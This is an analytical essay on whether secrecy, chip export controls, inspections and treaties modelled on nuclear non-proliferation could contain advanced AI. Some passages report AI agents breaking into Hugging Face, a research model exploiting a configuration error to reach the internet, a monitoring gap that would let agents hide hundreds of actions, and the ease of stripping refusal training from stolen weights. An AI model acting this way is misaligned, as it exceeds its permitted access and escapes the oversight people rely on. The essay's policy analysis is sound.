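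## Has secrecy contained other dual-use technologies, and would it contain advanced AI?

The effect of nuclear secrecy is hard to judge because a state with every document would still have needed fissile material. Encryption and virology are also dual-use but need no such material, so attempts to restrict them are a more direct test of what withholding information can do.

### Encryption from the 1970s to 2000

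Until the 1970s, governments did most of the serious research on encryption, which scrambles a message so that only the intended reader can recover it. Around 1970 James Ellis, who worked for the British intelligence agency GCHQ, had the idea of public-key cryptography, in which a person publishes one key that anyone can use to lock a message and keeps private the key that unlocks it. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. GCHQ kept the work secret until 1997, and apparently nobody leaked it. But Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the same idea in the United States in 1976, and three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced essentially Cocks's method in 1977. Secrecy had kept the idea from the public for about six years and the method for about four.

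The US government then tried to stop the technology from spreading abroad. In 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ, warned an engineering society that publishing such research might break arms export law. The researchers presented their work anyway. Controls on products lasted longer. The government classed strong encryption software as a munition, so American companies sold weaker versions overseas. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, which gave ordinary computer users strong encryption, and copies soon appeared outside the country. Prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case in 1996. By then his supporters had printed the code as a book, which the export rules did not cover and which anyone abroad could scan back into a computer. The government relaxed most of the rules in 2000.

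The export rules may look more effective than they were. Personal computers were too slow to run public-key encryption comfortably until about 1990, so for more than a decade the cost of hardware was a major limit on its use. Once computers were fast enough, the rules failed within ten years.

### The dispute over bird flu research

The H5N1 bird flu virus has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads between people. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each submitted a paper about versions of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. That December an American advisory board on biosecurity asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to print the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work, the first time it had made such a request.

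Supporters of the request argued that nobody could take the details back if they turned out to be dangerous. Opponents replied that public health laboratories needed the details to recognise similar changes in wild viruses. Officials looked for a way to give the full papers only to scientists who needed them, but could not set one up in time. Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta that September, and reviewers had the manuscripts.

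In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions of both papers and changed its mind, voting unanimously on Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 on Fouchier's. Both had been published in full by June. The attempt at secrecy delayed publication by about half a year, but it came too late to do much more because the board saw the work only after two groups had finished it.

### What can an AI developer keep secret?

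An AI model like those behind ChatGPT consists mainly of a great many numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training the model on data. Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers, keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and let customers send in requests. Developers of open-weight models, many of them Chinese, let anyone download the weights. A developer can also keep secret its training methods, its data, and the fact that a model can do something new.

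The weights are the part that differs most from nuclear secrets. They are similar to the computer virus Wellerstein mentioned to D'Agostino, because a virus's code is the finished technology. Soviet engineers who received Fuchs's description of the American bomb still had to check it, build reactors and make plutonium. Someone who steals a model's weights needs only suitable computers and some ordinary engineering to run the model. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive.

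Running a large model takes specialised chips, so chip controls still matter after a theft, but running a model costs far less than training one. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on a simulated attack against a company network. At advertised prices, one long attempt cost about $46 with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another, DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A thief could also remove many of the safeguards. AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often easily undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and the developer can no longer monitor or ban the user.

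Someone who stole a model's weights would not gain the ability to train the next model, just as Ukraine in 1992 had finished warheads but no plant to replace them. Weights do not decay as warheads do, but better models soon make them outdated. Even so, stealing weights would transfer much more than stealing a weapon drawing. The *Financial Times* has reported gaps in how Anthropic and OpenAI protect their models from state espionage, according to enikos.gr's *Προειδοποίηση από OpenAI και Anthropic για ευπάθειες στην κρυπτογράφηση του Διαδικτύου* (2026).

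Training methods are more like the nuclear secrets of the 1940s. Engineers can write some of them down, while others depend on tacit knowledge of what to do when a long training run goes wrong. Data falls in between. Much of it comes from the public internet, but developers also pay experts to write problems and answers. A competitor would have to pay for its own or copy theirs.

The existence of a capability is the hardest thing to hide, because customers can discover it once the model is on sale. Announcing a capability can also help competitors, as Smyth thought Hiroshima had done. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They are withholding the methods and the dates of discovery. But every other laboratory now knows that such a search can succeed,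 that the weaknesses are in the mathematics, and that they do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies could hardly have disclosed less, since few organisations would replace working encryption without being told why.

### Four ways around the secret

The same announcement is an example of independent rediscovery, since Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses separately, within what they describe as recent months. They defend their research by citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. GCHQ's experience supports her argument, and AI seems to have shortened the interval between discoveries from years to months. However, the two companies have similar staff, methods and hardware, so the timing of their discoveries is weaker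 evidence of how soon a poorer laboratory would find the same weaknesses.

Employees also take methods with them when they change jobs, and the law can't make them forget which approaches failed. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. California, where both companies have their headquarters, generally does not enforce contracts that forbid employees from joining a competitor. Stealing trade secrets is still a crime in the United States, and prosecutors won a conviction against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, for taking the company's AI secrets.

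A competitor can also learn from a model without seeing its weights by training another model on large numbers of its answers, which is called distillation. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Chinese laboratories are widely believed to have made much of their recent progress this way, though several deny it. American companies have responded by hiding their models' step-by-step reasoning from users and trying to detect bulk copying. Distillation has no close nuclear equivalent, because no country could learn to make plutonium by studying another country's explosions. An AI company has to sell access to its model to earn money, and the answers it sells reveal some of what the model has learned.

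The last route is open release, in which a developer publishes its model's weights. Other developers' secrecy then protects only the capabilities that the best published model lacks. Similarly, American secrecy did little to hold back Israel once France was willing to help.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Several groups have measured that lead. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score of general capability, and its *Open-weight models* lists a newer estimate for cyber-attack tasks. AISI uses its own cyber-attack tests. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts back from an open-weight model's release date to that of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as well.

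| Estimate | What it measures | Lag of the leading open-weight models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, models of January to September 2025 | Cyber-attack tasks | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber-attack tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber-attack tasks | 6 to 7 months |
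| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability, best open-weight model | 93 days |

All these lags are under a year, but a model can be further behind in a particular skill than in general capability. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 95 days behind at release by Raschka's measure, but British and American government testers found it much weaker than the leading closed models at cyber-attacks. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two best closed models. On 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did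 so on about 20.

Distillation might explain part of this difference. If closed models refuse to help customers with serious attacks, competitors have fewer such answers to copy. Restricting a dangerous skill would then slow its spread more than secrecy slows general progress. The evidence is thin, though, because AISI found a lag of only four months on 70 short cyber-attack tasks, the same as Epoch AI's general figure. AISI's estimate of nearly seven months came from longer simulated attacks, which it treats as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

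The lag may now be growing. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of the new defences against distillation and tighter limits on renting advanced chips. If so, secrecy would be only part of the cause.

Cheaper training works in the other direction. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms halve the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, but their range ran from 5 to 14 months. This corresponds to a saving of anywhere from 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. If *g* is this yearly factor, a competitor with one-tenth of the leader's compute can match today's leading model after

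log 10 / log *g* years,

which comes to about 3.9 years at the slow end and 1.4 years at the fast end. The measured lags are much shorter. Epoch AI's data include Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, which scored almost as well as OpenAI's GPT-5 less than six months after it, with about one-eleventh of the estimated training compute. Epoch AI calls the GPT-5 figure speculative, and developers can train their models to do well on public tests. But if the figures are even roughly right, followers are learning from the leaders, by distillation or in other ways, as well as benefiting from general progress.

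The need for fissile material kept the cost of a bomb programme (*C* in the earlier inequality) high for decades. In AI, the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls every year, so a secret that keeps a capability from a competitor now may not do so two years later.

### How much time does a secret buy?

Suppose a developer discovers on 1 January that its new model can break into company networks without human help. It tests the model for two months and releases it to customers on 1 March, with safeguards, while keeping the weights secret. If open-weight models match released models four to seven months later, a model with the same ability that anyone can download will appear between 1 July and 1 October.

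Keeping the weights secret has then delayed competitors by four to seven months, compared with publishing them on 1 March. Keeping the training methods secret accounts for only part of this delay, because a competitor that knew them would still need time to train a model. If training took three months, secrecy about methods would account for one to four months of the delay. Nobody has measured the real figure. A spy who copied the weights in April would cut the delay to one month for the government that employed him, but not for anyone else.

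AISI regards this interval as preparation time for defenders. A software company that gets access to the model on 1 March and needs three months to repair its products will finish before the open-weight version arrives. A hospital that needs a year to replace its systems will be exposed for five to eight months. How much secrecy helps therefore depends on how quickly the slowest important defender can act, just as the benefit of delaying a bomb programme depended on what diplomats did with the time.

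Some defenders plan to protect themselves against the encryption weaknesses years before others have to. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the middle of 2027. An executive order had already moved the deadline for US federal agencies from 2035 to 2030, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*. If the same lag of four to seven months applied from the December announcement, other people could have models able to find the weaknesses between April and July 2027. The two companies would be nearly ready by then, but federal agencies would still have more than two years until their deadline.

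This calculation is rough. The models that found the weaknesses are unreleased, so their lead over open-weight models may be longer than the measured lags, and finding a flaw in mathematics may be harder than the tasks testers use. The delay will not help protect some data, because the NSA warns that adversaries already store encrypted messages to read once they learn how.

### Does secrecy make AI safer?

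Outsiders cannot check a claim when the evidence for it is secret. The NSA called the companies' discoveries a "significant threat", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*. In a joint statement with two other government offices, it also said that AI advances posed no immediate and widespread threat to encryption, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. Both statements may be true, but a bank deciding how much to spend on new encryption has to take the government's word. Wellerstein warned D'Agostino that people who see elaborate secrecy may assume everything behind it is well run.

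Anthropic handled another discovery openly the same week. On 30 November it published papers on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards, including a theoretical attack that works only on keys far larger than anyone uses. It had first shown drafts to the US government and a group of outside cryptographers, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026). Members of the group then explained publicly why the attack was impractical, and one, Christopher Peikert of the University of Michigan, said a related family of designs now looked more secure. The public discussion was better informed than the one about the secret weaknesses, but publishing was also an easier decision because the attack threatened nobody.

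Secrecy about weights also holds back some safety research. Scientists studying why a model behaves as it does often need to examine or change its internal numbers, which they cannot do by sending requests to a company's server. The company may also alter or withdraw the model before anyone can repeat their experiment. AISI itself uses open weights for some of its work.

Open models can also help with defence. When OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI replies in the same article that the industry "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities", because a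 criminal gang can change its tactics within a week and a hospital cannot. Epoch AI's researchers found evidence for his concern about speed when they used the open-weight model GLM-5.3 to turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each.

The best argument for restricting dangerous models is that a developer can publish the weights later but cannot take them back once they are published. AISI makes this point about models, and Lewis Strauss made it about nuclear secrets in the 1950s. The argument has a weakness that Wellerstein found in nuclear classification, where an official who considers one document at a time will hardly ever release anything.

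AI developers can make the opposite mistake. Before releasing its gpt-oss open-weight models in 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology. It judged that publishing the models would add little risk, partly because other open-weight models were already nearly as good. This reasoning is sound for any single release, but if every developer compares its model only with the last one published, a series of small steps can make a dangerous capability public without anyone deciding to.

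Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, doubt that restriction can achieve much. They argue that people can copy AI knowledge indefinitely and that nothing in AI is as easy to withhold as fissile material, so controls only give the leader a temporary advantage. They also argue that even a crude nuclear weapon changes a state's position completely, while the value of AI increases gradually with performance. Preventing the spread of AI will be harder still, they write, if open-weight models that follow closely behind are good enough for most uses. The lag figures support their view that controls only delay the spread of AI. But gradual improvement can still cross dangerous thresholds. A model that can complete an attack on a hospital network is more dangerous than one that stops halfway, and a delay of several months before everyone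 has the more capable model could prevent real harm if defenders use that time.

In 2019, OpenAI tried a staged release of its text-writing model GPT-2, withholding the largest version for nine months because it feared misuse. Two recent graduates built their own version within six months, using about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI published the full model that November and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Many researchers concluded from this that the fears had been exaggerated, but the harmlessness of a weak model is little guide to what a much stronger one would do.

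An AI developer can give selected researchers access to a model without giving them a copy that they could pass on, which the biosecurity board could not find a way to do with the bird flu papers in 2011. The researchers use the model on the developer's servers, with the safeguards switched off if necessary, and the developer can end their access later. The British and American testers used closed American models this way when they compared them with Kimi K3. Restricted release lets people outside the company check a dangerous capability without giving it to everyone, although the developer chooses whom to admit and some research still requires access to the weights.

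## Which other nuclear controls could work for advanced AI?

Besides withholding information, governments that wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons controlled fissile material, sent inspectors, and gave other governments reasons to do without the weapons. Each measure depended on particular conditions, and AI meets some of them better than others.

### Chips as the scarce input

Fissile material was worth controlling because every bomb needs it and few plants could make it. The nearest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip, most commonly a GPU, since training a leading model takes many thousands of them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce an AI treaty, describes how few companies make these chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, and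 only three companies make the fast memory that goes with them. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could build a secret factory for such chips today. By contrast, Kemp thinks nearly any state could now build a basic centrifuge.

Horowitz and Kahn expect this concentration to be temporary, because Chinese companies have strong economic reasons to catch up. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that these companies were "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He was defending American policy, but a sceptic of export controls could accept his estimate, because the disagreement is mostly about what happens after those years.

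Chips are harder to control than uranium in other ways. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched far below weapons grade, so an inspector who finds highly enriched uranium has some reason to suspect a weapons program. The chips that train a dangerous model can also recommend videos or forecast the weather, so an inspector who finds them learns little about what they are used for. Customers can also rent chips in another country over the internet, whereas a bomb-maker needs the uranium itself.

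The number of chips needed to train a model with a given ability also falls as algorithms improve. Physics sets a minimum for the fissile material in a bomb, so a limit on material stays meaningful for decades. Suppose that in January 2027 it takes 100,000 chips running for a few months to train a model with some dangerous ability. If better algorithms halve the necessary compute every eight months, the central estimate by Ho and colleagues, the same training would take 10,000 chips by spring 2029 and 1,000 by mid-2031. Chip controls can therefore hold a country back for longer if it wants to match the newest models than if it wants a particular ability and is prepared to wait.

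### American chip rules towards China

The United States has restricted sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China since 2022, but it loosened the rules in 2026 before tightening them again. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse licences for the Nvidia H200 and similar chips. The H200 is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which China still cannot buy. Exporters could ship to China at most half of what they had shipped to American customers, and an independent American laboratory had to test the chips.

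Officials later approved sales of about 880,000 of these less advanced chips, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026), but the approved chips were not necessarily delivered. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s because they were trying to build their own industry, and Nvidia said the same month that it had stopped selling them to China.

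Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that banning chip sales to China strengthens Chinese chipmakers by protecting them from American competition, while allowing sales would keep China dependent on American technology. He has an obvious commercial interest, but South Africa's case partly supports his argument. The United States lost most of its influence there after it cut off reactor fuel. However, South Africa already had its own enrichment process by then, whereas China does not yet make chips as good as Nvidia's best. China also has reason to build its own chip industry whether or not it can buy American chips.

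Smugglers have found ways around the rules, as Khan did with centrifuge parts. According to The Korea Times, investigators in Texas broke up a ring in 2025 that had allegedly relabelled Nvidia chips with the name of a fake company. In 2026 prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle servers worth billions of dollars to China. American officials are also investigating whether Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore, diverted chips there. But these cases also suggest that the controls add cost and risk, since people would have little reason to smuggle chips they could easily buy.

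Chinese companies have been able to get round the controls legally by renting computing power abroad. Chinese technology companies lease about 65 per cent of the data centre capacity in Johor, Malaysia. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against this (Legal 500, *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0*, 2026). An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give companies from China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If the data centre's operator will not disclose enough about its customers, the rule treats the exporter as knowing that it needs a licence. Exporters also need licences for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil,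 where officials think diversion is more likely.

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that suggests products and videos. Ordinary uses are again a problem, because officials have to rely on what a company says its chips are for. The same rule formally cancelled the Biden administration's controls on exporting model weights, which nobody had enforced. American export policy therefore now concentrates on hardware.

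Congress may soon go further. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December three bills had cleared the last obstacle to joining the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track or keep an inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains that the third, the Match Act, would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict chipmaking machines.

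The Match Act addresses a problem that nuclear exporters also had, which was getting other supplier countries to adopt and enforce the same controls. The 1974 trigger list was useful because the main suppliers agreed to it, but Pakistan could still buy from European suppliers while enforcement there was weak. ASML expects about 20 per cent of its revenue this year to come from China, so the Dutch would lose money because of a policy made largely in Washington. If allies do not agree, the bill requires the administration to apply American controls to their companies.

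### Could inspectors check a training run?

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes the IAEA as a model for AI, lists the methods the agency's inspectors combine: visits, cameras, satellite images, samples that reveal traces of nuclear material, and accounts that track the material from production to storage. In South Africa the accounts mattered most, because the operating records of one plant showed how much bomb material could exist.

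Inspectors could keep similar accounts for a data centre, in hours of chip use:

chip-hours available = chip-hours in declared work + idle chip-hours.

A site with 10,000 chips can provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors could measure use only to within 5 per cent, the operator could hide 360,000 chip-hours, equivalent to 500 chips running all month. That would hardly matter while forbidden training took 100,000 chips, but it would matter more as the number of chips needed fell.

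The accounts also cover only chips that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could monitor known sites and track new chips from the factory, and in the worst case could cut a site's power or halt chip production. They expect the search for chips already in hidden sites to be the first of these measures to fail. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but had located only 15 per cent of the total in specific buildings. Epoch AI worked from public sources and looked only for large sites, so intelligence agencies could presumably find more.

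Satellites reliably spot data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The American rule on renting applies at about 750 chips and above, so officials will need sales and customer records to enforce it. Small centrifuge plants are also hard to find, as the Oak Ridge chemist warned in 1961. But uranium can leave traces that inspectors detect years later, while training a forbidden model leaves no comparable trace on the chip.

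In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the computer engineer Ansari reviewed 20 proposed methods and rated how ready each one was. The table shows five of them.

| Method | What it could show | Ansari's rating, April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud companies' billing records | Who used how many chips, and for how long | Usable now |
| Electricity metering | Whether a large computing site is running | Usable now for rough detection |
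| Software that classifies workloads | Whether chips are training an AI model | Usable now if the operator cooperates |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Who is renting large amounts of compute | Needs engineering work |
| Counters built into chips | How many calculations a chip has done | Needs research |

Classification software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work, as a treaty would require. Ansari ranks the methods a treaty would need most, such as tamper-resistant counters and cryptographic proof of what a company trained, among the least developed. He cites an estimate that counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If compute needs kept halving every eight months, the training inspectors wanted to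 catch would by then need less than a three-hundredth of the chips it needs today.

Existing regulation requires much less. European Union law places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, but it relies on those developers to report the figure. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to check such reports. He thinks it would be enough if tampering with the hardware left evidence, as it does with the seals that IAEA inspectors put on equipment.

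Tracking where chips are is closer to practical use. The Chip Security Act would allow companies to do it by inspecting sites, vouching for their customers, or having the chip send out a signal. In March 2026 the American semiconductor industry's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, but on 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use software that tracks the location of their chips. Foster seems to have been right that tracking is feasible, but it is not yet known how well the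 software works when a customer tries to fake a chip's location.

Location and chip-hours still do not show what a model can do. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that IAEA inspectors can count centrifuges without being as skilled as the people who built them, whereas judging an AI system's abilities takes expertise close to its developer's. This slightly overstates the contrast, because the IAEA needed a weapons engineer to understand South Africa's bomb programme, though one was enough. An agency that had to test every leading model would need many people whom AI companies also want to hire. The closest thing to such a staff is the group of British and American testers who examined Kimi K3.

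### What could anyone offer in return?

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty as conditional access to peaceful nuclear technology. Cullen O'Keefe's 2024 proposal "Chips for Peace", modelled on Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, applies the idea to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw on nuclear history, reports that participating countries would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits, and jointly withhold essential inputs from countries that stay out.

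The United States and its allies could make such an offer because they control the chips, and they already make smaller offers of this kind. Under rules from July 2026, the United States presumes that it will approve most chip sales to the United Arab Emirates, and approved buyers there need no licence. A country with no prospect of building a leading model might well accept inspections in exchange for reliable access to one.

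China is a harder case because it hopes to lead in AI. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that a rival will not think an AI agreement fair if it locks in one country's advantage. They also argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted fewer nuclear states. If they are right, offering China chips would not be enough unless China also saw unrestricted AI development as a danger to itself.

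A company that holds back has different worries, because it loses customers and investors to competitors that carry on. The most valuable thing to offer it is therefore a rule that also binds those competitors. Only governments can make such a rule, and a rule in one country would not bind a competitor in another. Governments could also use contracts to pay companies to delay, though a contract would have to be very large to make up for falling behind.

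The reactor fuel that Ukraine received for its warheads was specific, valuable and tied to their delivery, whereas the Budapest Memorandum set no penalty for breaking it. This suggests that a government asked to give up advanced AI should insist on benefits that arrive in stages as it complies, and on commitments that do not depend on a body where the most likely violator has a veto.

Access to chips or models suits staged delivery because a supplier can provide it month by month. But the supplier can also cut it off, and South Africa waited about five years for a refund on reactor fuel that was never delivered. A cautious buyer will want the chips on its own soil, but a cautious supplier will prefer to keep them where it can switch them off and rent out access, so either arrangement leaves one side at risk.

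### Restraint that outsiders can check

Inspectors could account for South Africa's uranium because it could be in only one place at a time. A company can keep copies of a model in many places, so an inspector who watches it delete one copy does not learn whether others remain.

A promise not to start a large training run is easier to check than a promise to destroy the trained model, because training needs a lot of hardware for a long time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, relies on this. Inspectors would monitor how declared sites used their chips. If they could not rule out forbidden training, the operators would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would keep confirming that they stayed off. This is much more intrusive than anything companies accept now. Outsiders can also see whether a company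 has released a model, but not whether its own staff are using it.

OpenAI's decisions in 2026 show how far restraint can go without such checks. The company slowed development in August. It gave two reasons in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*: its agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before, and early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might have reached the company's critical level for cyber-attacks. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI paused again in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. In November it said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it was holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, until it could meet its safety standards.

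OpenAI gave something up by making these pauses, and no law required them. But they followed its own accidents, and OpenAI alone decided when they ended. It restarted training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had meanwhile reviewed its internal systems and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The review is a useful precedent for inspection, but it was a pilot, and nothing suggests the reviewers could have stopped OpenAI from resuming.

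Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. One argument for this change is that a pause by one company achieves little if a less careful one overtakes it. But if every developer applied the same condition, none would pause while they were closely matched, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

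On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for advanced AI. The accord calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. It is voluntary and no one can enforce it in court. Like the Budapest Memorandum, it relies on the signatories to keep their word, though published audits would let others check whether they had.

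Governments have promised even less about their own programmes. After a summit in late September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about dangerous AI incidents. Bessent said in November that he also expected them to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. After Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should be involved in any major military operation that uses AI. He added that this would not affect the competition between the two countries. Their dispute over chip exports remained unresolved.

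Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the warning channel to work, both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. The nuclear precedent is slightly more encouraging, because the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, when neither was limiting its arsenal, and both signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty five years later.

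### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

The best-known proposal to treat advanced AI somewhat like nuclear weapons is *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in 2025 by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. As Hatz summarises it, the strategy has a non-proliferation part, which would secure chips and model weights and prevent misuse to keep dangerous AI from rogue actors. *Superintelligence Strategy* also calls for making the United States more competitive and for deterrence between great powers. Under this deterrent, called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", each power would refrain from racing to dominate the others with superintelligence because the others could sabotage its data centres.

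Iraq hid its nuclear work after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, which is a reason to doubt that sabotaging AI projects would be stabilising. A state that feared attacks on its large data centres could likewise spread its chips among smaller ones, where inspectors would have the most trouble finding them.

Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) goes further towards new institutions. It proposes an international AI agency and an agreement on secure chips, alongside national regulation and an American-led development partnership. Critics say that governments agreed about the nuclear danger in 1957, when the IAEA began, and do not agree about AI. Belfield replies that institutions can start small. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and the agency has since grown to include 92 per cent of UN members.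 The critics also overstate how much governments agreed in 1957, since Britain had just become a nuclear power and France and China were working towards becoming nuclear powers.

Horowitz and Kahn object to the whole comparison. They doubt that anyone can keep chips from a determined rival, and they argue that AI has too many uses to be compared with nuclear technology. Nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy, so a country can manage without nuclear technology, but a country without advanced AI might fall behind in most industries and would therefore resist controls. Supporters of controls can reply that they want to limit only the largest training runs and the most dangerous abilities, which would leave most uses alone. This reply is reasonable as long as dangerous training needs far more chips than ordinary business does, but it will gradually weaken as compute needs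 fall.

Their objection about inputs applies to nuclear history too. They describe the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something nobody else can get. Kemp's study suggests that the cartel lost that control over enrichment in the 1970s and 1980s, yet few states have built the bomb since. If Kemp is right, the comparison fails mainly because nearly every government has an economic reason to want advanced AI, while most never had much reason to want the bomb, and less because chips will spread.

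Horowitz and Kahn think AI's strategic value grows gradually, but they concede that superintelligence, if it is possible, might give its creator a lasting advantage. Much of their disagreement with Hendrycks and his co-authors stems from different forecasts of whether this will happen. People who expect such a breakthrough will accept burdensome controls to prevent a race towards it, but those who, like Horowitz and Kahn, consider the idea "ambiguous and unproven" will not.

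Hatz takes a middle position. She finds that many works she reviewed do not rely on AI being similar to nuclear weapons. Some use nuclear history as a warning, and others use it to show that governments have seriously considered radical plans before, such as the 1946 proposal for international ownership of dangerous nuclear facilities. A difference between the technologies can also be useful if it shows that a measure would fail for AI.

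Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on bodies that set standards, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration. Common standards would help with most uses of AI, and governments could have both standards and chip controls. But airlines follow international rules partly because they want permission to land in other countries. A government training a secret military model would need no such permission, so its data centre would still have to be found.
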